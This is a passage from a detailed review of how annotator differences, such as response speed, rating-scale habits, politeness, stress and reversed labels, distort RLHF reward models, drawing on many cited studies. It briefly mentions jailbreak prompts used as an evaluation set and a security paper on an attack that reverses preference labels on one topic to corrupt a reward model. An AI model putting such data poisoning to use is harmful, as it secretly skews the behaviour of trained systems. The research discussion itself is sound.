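Y is the choice, T the recorded time, t the predicted average time, r₀ a rough first estimate of the reward difference and r the final estimate. For Lena, the average choice and the average time are both 0.76. If the learner wrongly predicts a time of 0.6, dividing the average choice by the predicted time gives a reward difference of 0.76 / 0.6 = 1.27. With a first estimate of 0.9, the new loss gives (0.76 − 0.16 × 0.9) / 0.6 = 1.03, where 0.16 is the average time minus the predicted time. This is much closer to the true value of 1.

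Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear reward functions, a learner's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if it uses only choices, but only polynomially with their method, which also uses response times. In one simulation with a boundary of 2.5, mean squared error fell from 20.2 with choices alone to 10.1 with their method. Regret, the value the learner loses by picking worse options, fell less, from 0.376 to 0.309, and a simpler method that also used response times reached 0.317.

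The loss is robust to errors in the predicted time, but not to differences between annotators. The method assumes one reward function and one boundary, a, for everyone. If the boundary is unknown, the method learns v/a, which is sufficient for standard machine-learning tasks, according to the paper. That holds if everyone has the same a, but with both Lena and Omar in the data, the method would reproduce the error in the table.

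Slow reading causes trouble too. Sawarni and colleagues argue that a small mistake in the allowance for reading time has only a second-order effect, so it nearly disappears. This can't be right if the mistake affects every recorded time. Ruth's predicted time would then include the same extra unit as her recorded times, so the correction term would average zero and the result would still be 0.76 / 1.76 = 0.43.

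The researchers also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of people's preferences between generated images. They used its prompts and images but simulated the choices and response times with the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes.

### Annotators who want different things

Two papers from 2026 use response times to handle annotators with different values. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* considers a model that sees a few choices by a new type of person and has to predict that person's next choice without retraining. It proves that for some types of people the model can't do this from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, but can if it also sees response times.

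The proof that choices alone are not enough applies to a very simple transformer with one layer and linear attention. This model averages a person's choices and applies one fixed linear rule to the result. But average choices don't rise in proportion to preferences. In the paper's version of the model, reward differences of 1, 2 and 4 produce average choices of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96, and no linear rule can turn these back into 1, 2 and 4. Dividing the average choice by the average response time gives a value proportional to the reward difference.

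The paper describes adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, but the theorem doesn't establish that. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, enough varied choices by one person do determine a linear reward function, and ordinary logistic regression can find it. Still, in simulations, GPT-2, a full-sized transformer, adapted poorly to new types of people from choices alone. Its accuracy was 92.5% for familiar types and 69.4% for new ones. With response times added, it was 90.5% and 87.5%.

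In the theorem, the boundaries are +½ and −½ for every type of person. According to a footnote, any other value of a can be absorbed into the reward, but this works only for the choices. If a doubles, the preference looks twice as strong when estimated from choices and half as strong when estimated from the ratio, so no single adjustment fits both. This matters little for predicting one person's choices, since the order of the responses stays the same, but it matters more when a developer compares or averages people.

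In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) aim to find a population's average preference when annotators are anonymous and each makes a single choice. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer X by 0.5, 30% prefer Y by 2, and a = 1 for all of them. X wins about 52% of the choices, but the average preference is 0.25 in favour of Y. A developer who thinks strength should count would choose Y. Response times can help identify this preference, because the people who prefer Y decide in about half the time taken by those who prefer X.

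Echenique and colleagues prove that their method finds the true average as data accumulate, even though it isn't given the boundary a. On a dataset of real choices between rewards at different times, it did as well as a method that was given the boundary. With choices alone, the error stopped shrinking.

The method still requires all annotators to share the same boundary. It estimates that boundary mainly from the fastest responses, so if annotators differed in caution, the estimate would approach the boundary of the least cautious ones. The paper suggests adjustments in an appendix.

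Differences in caution can change which response a learner favours. Suppose half the annotators are like Omar and prefer X by 1, with a = 2, while the other half prefer Y by 0.8, with a = 1. The true average is 0.1 in favour of X. A learner that averages the two groups' ratios, 0.5 for X and 0.8 for Y, finds an average preference of 0.15 for Y. The cautious group's preference counts for less because that group took longer to decide. If caution varied between annotator pools in this way, a developer could make the same mistake as the seller who cut the price.

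### Comparing speeds within one annotator

A simple way to avoid this mistake is never to compare one person's speed with another's. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) groups the comparisons by annotator and ranks each annotator's choices from fastest to slowest. If someone makes three choices in 10, 20 and 40 seconds, training encourages the reward model to give the largest reward difference to the 10-second choice and the smallest to the 40-second one. Someone who takes 30, 60 and 120 seconds produces the same ranking, so general slowness has no effect.

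Each ranking ends with a dummy item whose reward difference is fixed at zero. This trains the reward model to score each chosen response above its rejected alternative. If an annotator has made only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated choices and response times. Each training set had only 50 comparisons, divided into five groups that stood in for annotators. They multiplied each group's times by a different random number. They also ran a version that pooled all the comparisons into one ranking and another that shuffled the times. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons.

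| Source of simulated choices and times | Choices alone | Ranked within each group | Pooled | Times shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random error | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

When the method ranked response speeds within each group, it needed 61 to 83% as much data to match a model trained on choices alone. The paper's main text describes the version that pooled the groups as slightly better than the baseline, but its detailed results show that this version was 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate than Bradley–Terry, which ignores response times.

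The differences in speed caused this loss. When the researchers removed them, the pooled version reached 81.2%, 80.6% and 76.0% on the three kinds of data, about the same as ranking within groups on the first two and slightly worse on the third. Similarly, with the simulated dog trainers, a learner that ignored silence did better than one that misinterpreted it.

This experiment comes closer than the other response-time experiments to testing a misread convention. Groups with the same preferences gave feedback differently, the learner interpreted them all the same way, and the researchers measured the effect on the reward. But the groups were artificial and the differences between them were large. The multipliers came from a distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, with negative values made positive, so one group could easily be several times slower than another.

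Ranking within annotators also depends on each person's faster choices reflecting stronger preferences. For some annotators, slower choices may reflect stronger preferences instead. Someone might guess quickly when two answers look equally good, but spend several minutes checking a claim before firmly rejecting the answer that contains it. Grouping by annotator wouldn't help in that case.

### Times from real annotators

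Kaufmann and colleagues also tried real response times, with much less success. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models. To allow for reading time, they grouped the comparisons by text length as well as by annotator. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the resulting model scored 47.2, compared with 47.7 for a version that used random rankings instead of the times and 52.6 for ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

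The recorded times therefore added no useful information. The researchers suggest that this is because the times included the work of rating several qualities of each response and justifying the choices. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it with a simpler form. In the same experiment, the score rose to 55.6 when the researchers ranked comparisons by how far four annotators agreed, which was a better measure of preference strength.

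Real response times have worked better in simpler tasks. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* used data from a study in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods. Given 16 example choices from people it had not seen in training, the model predicted their other choices with 63.1% accuracy without response times and 70.5% with them. Choosing between foods takes little reading, so this result may not apply to comparisons of long chatbot answers.

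Annotators can differ greatly in how fast they read long texts. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words each and rated them on six qualities. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. One especially fast annotator was an English major and professional reader who kept a steady pace and whose judgments did not noticeably skew the results. If the fastest and slowest annotators chose equally consistently, a learner that divided choices by response times would estimate the fastest annotator's preferences to be nearly four times as strong as the slowest's.

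That comparison is between individuals, not cultures. No study seems to have compared annotators' decision times between countries or languages, or between native and second-language readers, and then measured the effect on a reward model. People usually read more slowly in a second language, so Ruth's problem is probably real. Annotator pools may also differ in caution, as Omar and Lena do, but that is an open question. When Polish and Chinese listeners judged how willing a speaker was, they made allowances for a foreign accent, but a learner can't infer from a timestamp whether the annotator was reading in a foreign language.

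Some of the data needed for a comparison may already exist. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that even experiments not designed to study response times have timestamps from which researchers can recover them. Echenique and colleagues say that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, although MultiPref does, and that recording them would take little effort.

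The total time per item includes both reading and deciding, so a developer could show the two responses first, let annotators indicate when they have finished reading, and time only the choice that follows. If several pools of annotators judged the same pairs and repeated some of them later, the developer could compare each pool's consistency as well as its speed, and begin to separate caution from weak preference.

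## Surveys and preference data from several countries

Survey researchers have long had to interpret scores like Paul's 3. When average agreement scores for a statement are lower in one country than in another, they have to decide whether people there hold a different opinion or just use the numbers differently. They call the second a response style, a tendency to use a rating scale in a certain way whatever the question. An annotator who scores a chatbot's answer from 1 to 5 is doing much the same thing as a survey respondent, so research on response styles is the best guide to whether annotator pools use scores differently, though it doesn't cover how those scores affect a reward model.

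### The middle and the ends of the scale

*Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) analysed questionnaires in which 5,162 eleventh-grade students answered 57 questions about school and daily life on seven-point scales. The table shows how many times an average student chose the midpoint or one of the ends.

| | Japan | Taiwan | Canada | United States |
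|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 944 | 1,357 | 687 | 2,174 |
| Midpoint (4) | 17.0 | 15.0 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Ends (1 or 7) | 13.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 15.0 |

The Japanese and Taiwanese groups chose the midpoint more often than the American and Canadian groups. American students used the ends of the scale more than the other three groups, while Canadians did not differ significantly from the Japanese or Taiwanese in how often they used them.

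The researchers call these differences small, and most of the variation is between students in the same country. The published means and standard deviations imply that country accounts for about 10% of the variation in midpoint use and 2% of the variation in use of the ends of the scale. In roughly 72% of random pairs of one Japanese and one American student, the Japanese student would have used the midpoint more. A developer who applied one national correction to every Japanese annotator might improve the average but would still be wrong about many individuals.

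Chen, Lee and Stevenson checked whether response styles had distorted their comparisons between countries. They merged the three points on each side of the scale, so that it no longer mattered whether someone chose 5 or 7, and then dropped the midpoint answers as well. Country explained an average of 20% of the variation in answers on the original scale, 22% after the first change and 20% after the second. The correction made more difference to the comparison between Canada and the United States, whose averages were already close. They differed significantly on 27 questions before the correction and on 16 after it. Response styles may therefore matter little when one chatbot answer is much better than another, but more when the two are nearly equal.

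Correcting the data by dropping midpoint answers assumes that the people who chose the midpoint would otherwise have split like everyone else. Developers make a similar assumption when they discard ties. The correction also doesn't account for a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

### Agreement, and the wording of the form

Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarises a 2006 study of 26 countries. Respondents in southern Europe and most of Latin America agreed more readily than those in northern and western Europe. Japan had the least agreement, the most disagreement and the most answers in the middle of the scale of all the countries.

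Chinese respondents also favoured the middle, but Indians and Malaysians showed nearly the opposite pattern, so there was no common Asian style. Within Malaysia, ethnic Chinese respondents generally fell between Malays and people in mainland China and Hong Kong. Even a country can therefore be too large a unit for describing a convention. The size of the problem is also uncertain. *An examination of acquiescent response styles in cross-cultural research* (Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues, 2009) found only preliminary evidence that agreement bias has a small but systematic effect on survey answers.

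A response style often appears in a population under one question format but not another, which suggests that it isn't a fixed trait of that population. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that differences between nationalities were not stable when the question format changed.

Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, found something similar in 16 countries. They compared 1,965 undergraduates who used five-point scales with 1,714 MBA students who used seven-point scales. Midpoint answers made up 21% of responses on the five-point scales and 13% on the seven-point scales. Some of this difference is automatic, because people answering at random would choose the midpoint 20% of the time on five points and 14% on seven. But differences between countries, measured by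 the F statistic, were also smaller on the seven-point scales, by 69% for use of the midpoint, 57% for use of the ends and 28% for agreement. The two groups of students also differed in age and answered partly different questions, so the longer scale may not explain all of these results.

Translation can also shift a scale. Harzing and colleagues cite an experiment in which the English words "good" and "very good" scored 74 and 87 for strength, while their Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101. On those figures, a Japanese annotator who presses "good" gives slightly stronger praise than an American who presses "very good".

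Using English for everyone creates its own problems. Earlier research by Harzing found smaller differences between countries when people answered in English than when they answered in their own language, and people with weaker English chose the middle option more often. Harzing suggests that they lacked the confidence to give a decisive answer. A developer who collected feedback only in English could miss real differences in values and add midpoint answers that only reflect uncertainty about the wording.

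Harzing and colleagues prefer rankings to ratings. They described problems at work and asked people to rank the best three of seven solutions. Everyone assigns the same three ranks, so nobody can give more extreme or more agreeable answers than anyone else. For the same reason, Ines and Paul would make the same pairwise choices. Removing these differences in style doesn't prove that the rankings are accurate, although they did group the countries much as earlier research on culture had.

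### Politeness towards the person asking

Rankings and choices remove differences in how people use rating scales, but people can still choose an option to please whoever is asking. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in *Yours is Better!* (2012) with 450 men in Bangalore, India, who were either auto rickshaw drivers or students at an elite university.

In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same video clip on two identical phones and mentioned that one of them used her new video player. She asked participants to say honestly which looked better, or whether they looked the same. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the phone with her player, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference.

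In the second experiment, the researchers made one clip visibly worse by lowering its resolution and halving its frame rate. The table shows the results for three groups of 50 drivers.

| Interviewer | Preferred the poor clip | Preferred the good clip | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed neither clip | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Local woman who claimed the poor clip | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Foreign woman with a translator, who claimed the poor clip | 27 | 19 | 4 |

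With the foreign interviewer, more drivers chose the poor clip than the good one. A developer who discarded the ties and applied the Bradley–Terry formula would find a reward gap of 2.25 in favour of the good clip in the first row and 0.35 in favour of the poor clip in the last row. Students were less affected, but 10 of 50 preferred the poor clip when the foreign interviewer claimed it, compared with 1 of 50 when she didn't.

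The number of ties also differed between interviewers. When the clips were identical, 22 of 50 drivers correctly told the local interviewer that they looked the same, but only 8 of 50 told the foreign interviewer so. Dell and colleagues left ties out of their statistical test, and without them the difference between the two interviewers was not significant in the first experiment (p = 0.13) but was significant in the second.

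This shows that two groups can respond very differently to the same question about the same objects. But the drivers and students lived in the same city and differed in income, education and status relative to the interviewer, so the experiment is better evidence about social distance than about national culture.

The interviewer was also standing next to the rickshaw, whereas annotators usually work through a web page and don't know which response the developer hopes will win. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* gives a sense of how strong such pressure is in general. It combines 252 effects from 52 studies that varied explicit cues about what the experimenter expected. On average, the cues moved answers towards the expectation by 0.21 standard deviations, though the effects varied widely. At that size, someone who received the cue would score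 higher than someone who didn't about 56% of the time.

A developer can remove a polite annotator's reason to favour one response by hiding which model wrote it, but the annotator can still be generous to both. Politeness may therefore affect single scores and thumbs-up ratings more than blind comparisons.

### Reading scores against a shared example

In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes, a way to correct for differences in how people use rating scales. Everyone rates the same described cases, and the researcher compares each person's other ratings with those. In their best-known example, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico, where voters had recently removed a party that had ruled for decades. Respondents also rated how much say several fictional people had. When the researchers compared each respondent's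 self-rating with these ratings, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

The same method would work for annotators. Suppose Ines and Paul each score two sample answers before they score a new one. One sample has a small mistake, and the other is adequate.

| | Sample with a small mistake | Adequate sample | New answer | Where the new answer falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 3 | 5 | 4 | Between the samples |
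| Paul | 2 | 3 | 3 | Level with the adequate sample |

Ines gives the new answer the higher number, but Paul rates it higher relative to the same two samples. The developer would use the last column and ignore the raw scores. This can't recover everything, because if a third answer were much better than adequate, Paul could give it a 5, but Ines has already used her highest score.

The method relies on people scoring the samples the same way they score everything else, and on everyone seeing the same quality in the samples. As with test responses of known quality, the second assumption is easier to make for sums than for advice. But Paul may score arithmetic strictly and advice leniently, so his scores on sums would be little help in working out how he scores advice.

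Some evidence suggests that such corrections matter. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries*, people in 22 samples rated themselves and 30 fictional characters. The researchers used the ratings of the characters to measure how often each sample chose the ends and the middle of the scale. Correcting the self-ratings for these tendencies changed the samples' ranking on conscientiousness.

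The two corrections work differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the study of students, where correction made little difference. Merging points on a scale only discards detail, whereas the ratings of shared characters measure the habit on material that is identical for everyone. The results also concern different things, since a ranking can change when several averages are close together, even if the large gaps remain.

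### Three large preference datasets

Surveys show that groups can use scales differently, but the surveys cover jobs, schools and personalities. To learn about annotators, we need judgments of text. PRISM, one dataset of such judgments, supplied the earlier example about the South African president. D3CODE, which Aida Davani and colleagues released in 2024, contains judgments of offensive language. Community Alignment, which Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, contains comparisons of chatbot responses.

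| Dataset | People | Feedback act | Main obstacle to separating values from conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people in 75 countries | Score out of 100 for each response | Participants wrote their own prompts |
| D3CODE | More than 4,000 people in 21 countries | Rating of how offensive a sentence is | The measure of values also uses rating scales |
| Community Alignment | People in 5 countries, almost 200,000 comparisons | Choice of the best response | No scores to compare with the choices |

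PRISM contains both scores and choices, but the choices can't serve as an independent check on the scores because participants did not make them separately. The response with the highest score became the chosen one, and the conversation continued from there. Any annotator who gives better responses higher numbers will therefore produce the same choices, whatever part of the scale they use. If participants had chosen separately, a difference between two countries in scores but not in choices would probably come from scale use.

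Participants also held their own conversations, so people in different countries scored different responses. A low average in one country could reflect strict scoring, high standards or poor answers to the questions people there asked. Raj's analysis, still the most relevant, found no reliable link between region and scoring habits in PRISM. But the participants wrote almost entirely in English, which the survey evidence suggests may shrink differences between countries.

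D3CODE avoids comparing regions on different material, because people in eight world regions judged the offensiveness of sentences from the same pool of about 4,500 English sentences. Davani and colleagues found substantial differences between regions. They also gave participants a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity, and found that participants' individual values were related to their judgments.

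This suggests that the regional differences partly reflect values. The evidence would be stronger if the questionnaire used something other than rating scales. Someone who favors the top of any scale will tend to rate sentences as very offensive and moral principles as very important, so response style alone could produce a correlation between the two ratings.

In Community Alignment, annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India picked the best of four responses. A choice has no offset or midpoint, so the scale habits found in surveys can't explain differences between countries. In a related survey of 15,000 people from the same five countries, Zhang and colleagues found that people's preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models did. This is good evidence that people want different things, but it reveals little about conventions, because the format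 leaves so little room for them to affect the answers.

A better design would have the same pools score and choose between the same responses, as two separate tasks. Suppose pool A gives two responses average scores of 4.4 and 3.6, while pool B gives them 3.5 and 3.1. When asked to choose, 70% of each pool picks the first. The two pools see a similar difference between the responses, so pool B's narrower gap probably comes from how it uses the scale. The choices don't explain why pool B's scores are lower overall, since its members may think less of both responses. To find out, the developer would still need shared samples and would have to assume that both pools see the same quality in them.

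### What one winner leaves out

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that forcing people to choose has a drawback. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot responses to 107 locally relevant prompts. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each one as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. Participants could accept all three or none.

For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three participants accepted more than one response. A system that keeps only the most popular response would discard the others. The paper's example is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. Either year can be a reasonable answer, depending on what someone means by Malaysia.

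The 79% figure mainly reflects the fact that participants were fairly lenient. They accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each judgment had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The reasons participants wrote are better evidence of different cultural or historical interpretations.

Chua and colleagues warn against treating a country as one annotator pool. They recruited people from Malaysia's Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous groups but assigned prompts at random without balancing the groups on each prompt, so their data can't show how the groups differ. They also didn't train a reward model. "Acceptable" has the same ambiguity as a score of 3, because one person may accept anything harmless while another accepts only an answer they would give themselves.

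### Consistent annotators with different conventions

Developers often look for unreliable annotators by asking them to judge something twice. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 cases in the existing PRISM dataset in which someone scored an identical prompt and response differently by at least 15 points out of 100. The average difference was 35 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

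The paper's overall rates are harder to interpret. The main text reports conflicting scores in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items from PRISM, or 20%, while an appendix reports them in 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The larger set probably includes different responses to the same prompt, since PRISM participants usually scored several at once, and a good annotator should give those different scores.

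Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the result when many people's ratings are combined. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance in random sets of the same person's ratings

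The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, not by the full 13.2 points given in the abstract.

The paper also reports that removing these annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In the detailed simulation, which drew five annotators at a time, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent annotators, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these counts as a share of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. Removing the inconsistent annotators would account for only about 11%. Either figure shows that the choice of annotators matters when few people judge each prompt.

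It is less clear that the excluded people were unreliable. Prompts within one theme can differ widely in harmfulness, so a careful annotator who rates a request for instructions at 90 and a request for safety advice at 5 will have a higher variance for that theme than someone who treats every mention of the subject as dangerous. Filtering by this measure could therefore favour one convention for rating harm over another. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so there is no sign that the filter removed a particular group, but their analysis of 97 annotators could not rule out small effects.

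Even a perfect consistency check would not detect a stable difference in convention between annotators. If Paul scores the same answer again a week later, his convention affects both scores equally and cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. Paul's two 3s and Ines's two 5s all pass because the check compares each annotator's scores only with that annotator's own earlier scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about the word "helpful". One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, and each can apply their own definition consistently. They argue that before combining ratings, developers should test for measurement invariance, which means that a question or scale works the same way in every group. If the condition fails, the remedy is to fix the question, because giving each group its own reward model would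 treat a misunderstanding as a difference in values.

A simple version of the condition uses the equation

score = a + b × quality + random error

The scale is invariant if a and b are the same in every group. If only b is the same, a developer can compare differences between responses within each group but can't compare the groups' averages.

One common test, differential item functioning, compares several questions at once. Suppose two groups rate the same set of responses for accuracy, usefulness and tone. Group A averages 4 on all three, and group B averages 4, 4 and 3. The question about tone stands out, so the researcher can investigate whether the groups interpret it differently. But if group B averages 3 on everything, no question stands out, and researchers usually conclude that group B thinks less of the responses. The test would therefore miss a convention that lowers every score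 equally. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, which is more likely to reveal such a convention.

### Differences that come from working conditions

Annotator pools may also differ because of the work their members do. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress may change which responses people prefer. They expect annotators who read a lot of distressing material to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no data from annotators. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, with little from people who compare chatbot responses.

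Their calculation shows how a modest shift could matter. If a share f of the judgments comes from stressed annotators, and stress raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by δ, the recorded preference for that response rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a preference of 50% becomes 53%, which gives the comforting response a reward advantage of 0.12. With the penalty weight τ = 0.1 used earlier, that advantage would multiply the policy's odds of giving the comforting response by exp(1.2), or about 3.3.

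Hiring more people under the same conditions might also add little information. In another of the paper's examples, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide as much information as about 48 independent annotators, because people in the same group tend to make the same errors.

Working conditions can confound any comparison between countries. Companies often hire annotators through a few contractors in particular places, so one country's pool may also have the worst schedule or the most disturbing material. A researcher could find a stable difference between two countries, confirm it with repeated judgments and attribute it to culture when working conditions caused it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat culture cautiously, noting that variation within groups is large. Developers who record annotators' identities and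 assignments could follow the same people as their work changes. If those annotators' preferences changed with their workload, stress would be a better explanation than cultural convention.

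## Reward models trained on annotators who differ

Culture, workload and taste may affect an annotator's choices, but a standard reward model receives only the prompt and the responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the model. Their examples include the annotator's identity, the objective the annotator has in mind and human error. They also mention annotators who interpret the same labelling instructions differently, which comes close to a difference in feedback convention.

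### How conflicting choices become one ranking

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer X to Y and Y to Z, while the other 40% prefer Y to Z and Z to X. The model ranks Y first, because Y beats the others 70% of the time on average and X only 60%, even though most annotators prefer X.

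| Response | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A majority of annotators prefer X to each of the other responses, but Y gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to Z. The formula therefore predicts that Y will beat X 58% of the time, although only 40% of annotators prefer Y to X. If the developer had left out Z, X would have gotten the highest reward.

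Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport. If the people who like X best pretended to like Y least, the averages would be 60% for X, 50% for Z and 40% for Y, and X would win. These tactical choices would differ systematically from the annotators' opinions.

The paper's main example is a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer worth 1 point less to 80% of users and 10 points more to the other 20%. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but the answer loses 80% of its comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, no matter how many there are.

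The users in this example differ in values, but the theorem depends only on the recorded choices, so it also applies to annotators who differ in conventions. In the paper's formal model, an annotator with a reversed convention looks exactly like one with the opposite values. The learned ranking still generally follows the average worth if hidden context disturbs every response in the same random way. This resembles the earlier finding that a mix of conventions favours some content only if the mix varies with content.

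### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these ideas on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. These different instructions have much the same effect as a difference in values. The researchers trained reward models on each half separately and on both together, without recording which objective applied to each comparison. They counted how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

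| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use distributional preference learning, which the paper introduces. The reward model gives each response a probability for every step on a range of scores, rather than a single score. A wide spread suggests that something unrecorded affects what annotators think of the response. The cautious score is the 1st percentile of this distribution, so a response that some annotators would strongly reject scores badly even if most would like it.

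The method also detected the mixture without any information about the objectives. The responses explained 63% of the variation in scores when the model trained on helpfulness data, 53% with harmlessness data and 41% with both. But a wide spread does not show why choices conflict. If one annotator pool marked down refusals by convention, refusals would have a wide spread and the cautious score would penalise them further. The researchers tested only the reward models' scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

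*Diverging Preferences* (2024) later found that ordinary reward models hide such conflicts, favouring one response about as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree, even if training includes every annotator's label. This holds whatever the cause of the disagreement, so the strength of a model's preference can't help separate differences in values from differences in conventions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that even giving the model the annotator's objective wasn't enough when each objective came with its own kind of prompt.

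### Reversing labels on purpose

Researchers can also create disagreement by reversing some of the labels in a dataset. A reversed label might represent a slip, a careless worker or a convention opposite to the expected one, so these experiments measure the damage from reversed labels whatever the cause.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result. With 10% reversed, accuracy on untouched test pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% reversed and dropped to chance at 50%. The average reward gap between the better and worse responses shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Under the label-reversal formula, any gap should halve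 when 25% of labels are reversed, so the larger model kept more of its signal than the formula predicts.

Wu measured the effect on a policy by having a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and letting each reward model pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones. The corrupted reward model's own scores still rose as it chose from more responses, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the policy was improving. The test measures the effect of selecting responses, not of training a policy, and any errors in the original labels also affect the reward model used to score the picks.

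Wu nearly destroyed the signal by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The smaller model changed its preferred response in 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second, compared with 20% when Wu reversed the same share at random. This is worrying because conventions probably matter most when two responses are nearly equal and politeness or the wording of a form can decide the choice.

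*When Human Preferences Flip* reports that accuracy falls sharply as the share of simulated preference flips rises, when those flips depend on the content of the responses. Real disagreement may have a similar pattern. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. It estimates that 39% of the human labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, though this figure may include differences in values and conventions as well as mistakes.

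*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), a security paper, describes an attack that reverses labels on one topic and makes the reward model score responses on that topic wrongly. No comparable experiment seems to have reversed the labels of only one group of real annotators.

One experiment comes close to simulating a convention. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on comparisons graded on a seven-level scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. Their method learns thresholds, such as how large a reward difference has to be before annotators call a response "better" rather than "slightly better". The researchers then corrupted the labels in two ways and measured accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench.

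| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 84.3% |
| Every label moved one level up or down | 84.6% |
| Half the labels replaced at random | 75.7% |
| All labels replaced at random | 53.2% |

In the paper's one-level shift, each label had an equal chance of moving up or down, so the errors largely cancelled. The paper nonetheless calls the shift "systematic" and presents it as a model of annotators who consistently use the wrong thresholds. The experiment shows that reward models tolerate small random errors, but it didn't test a shared convention, such as never going beyond "slightly better", which would always move labels towards the middle.

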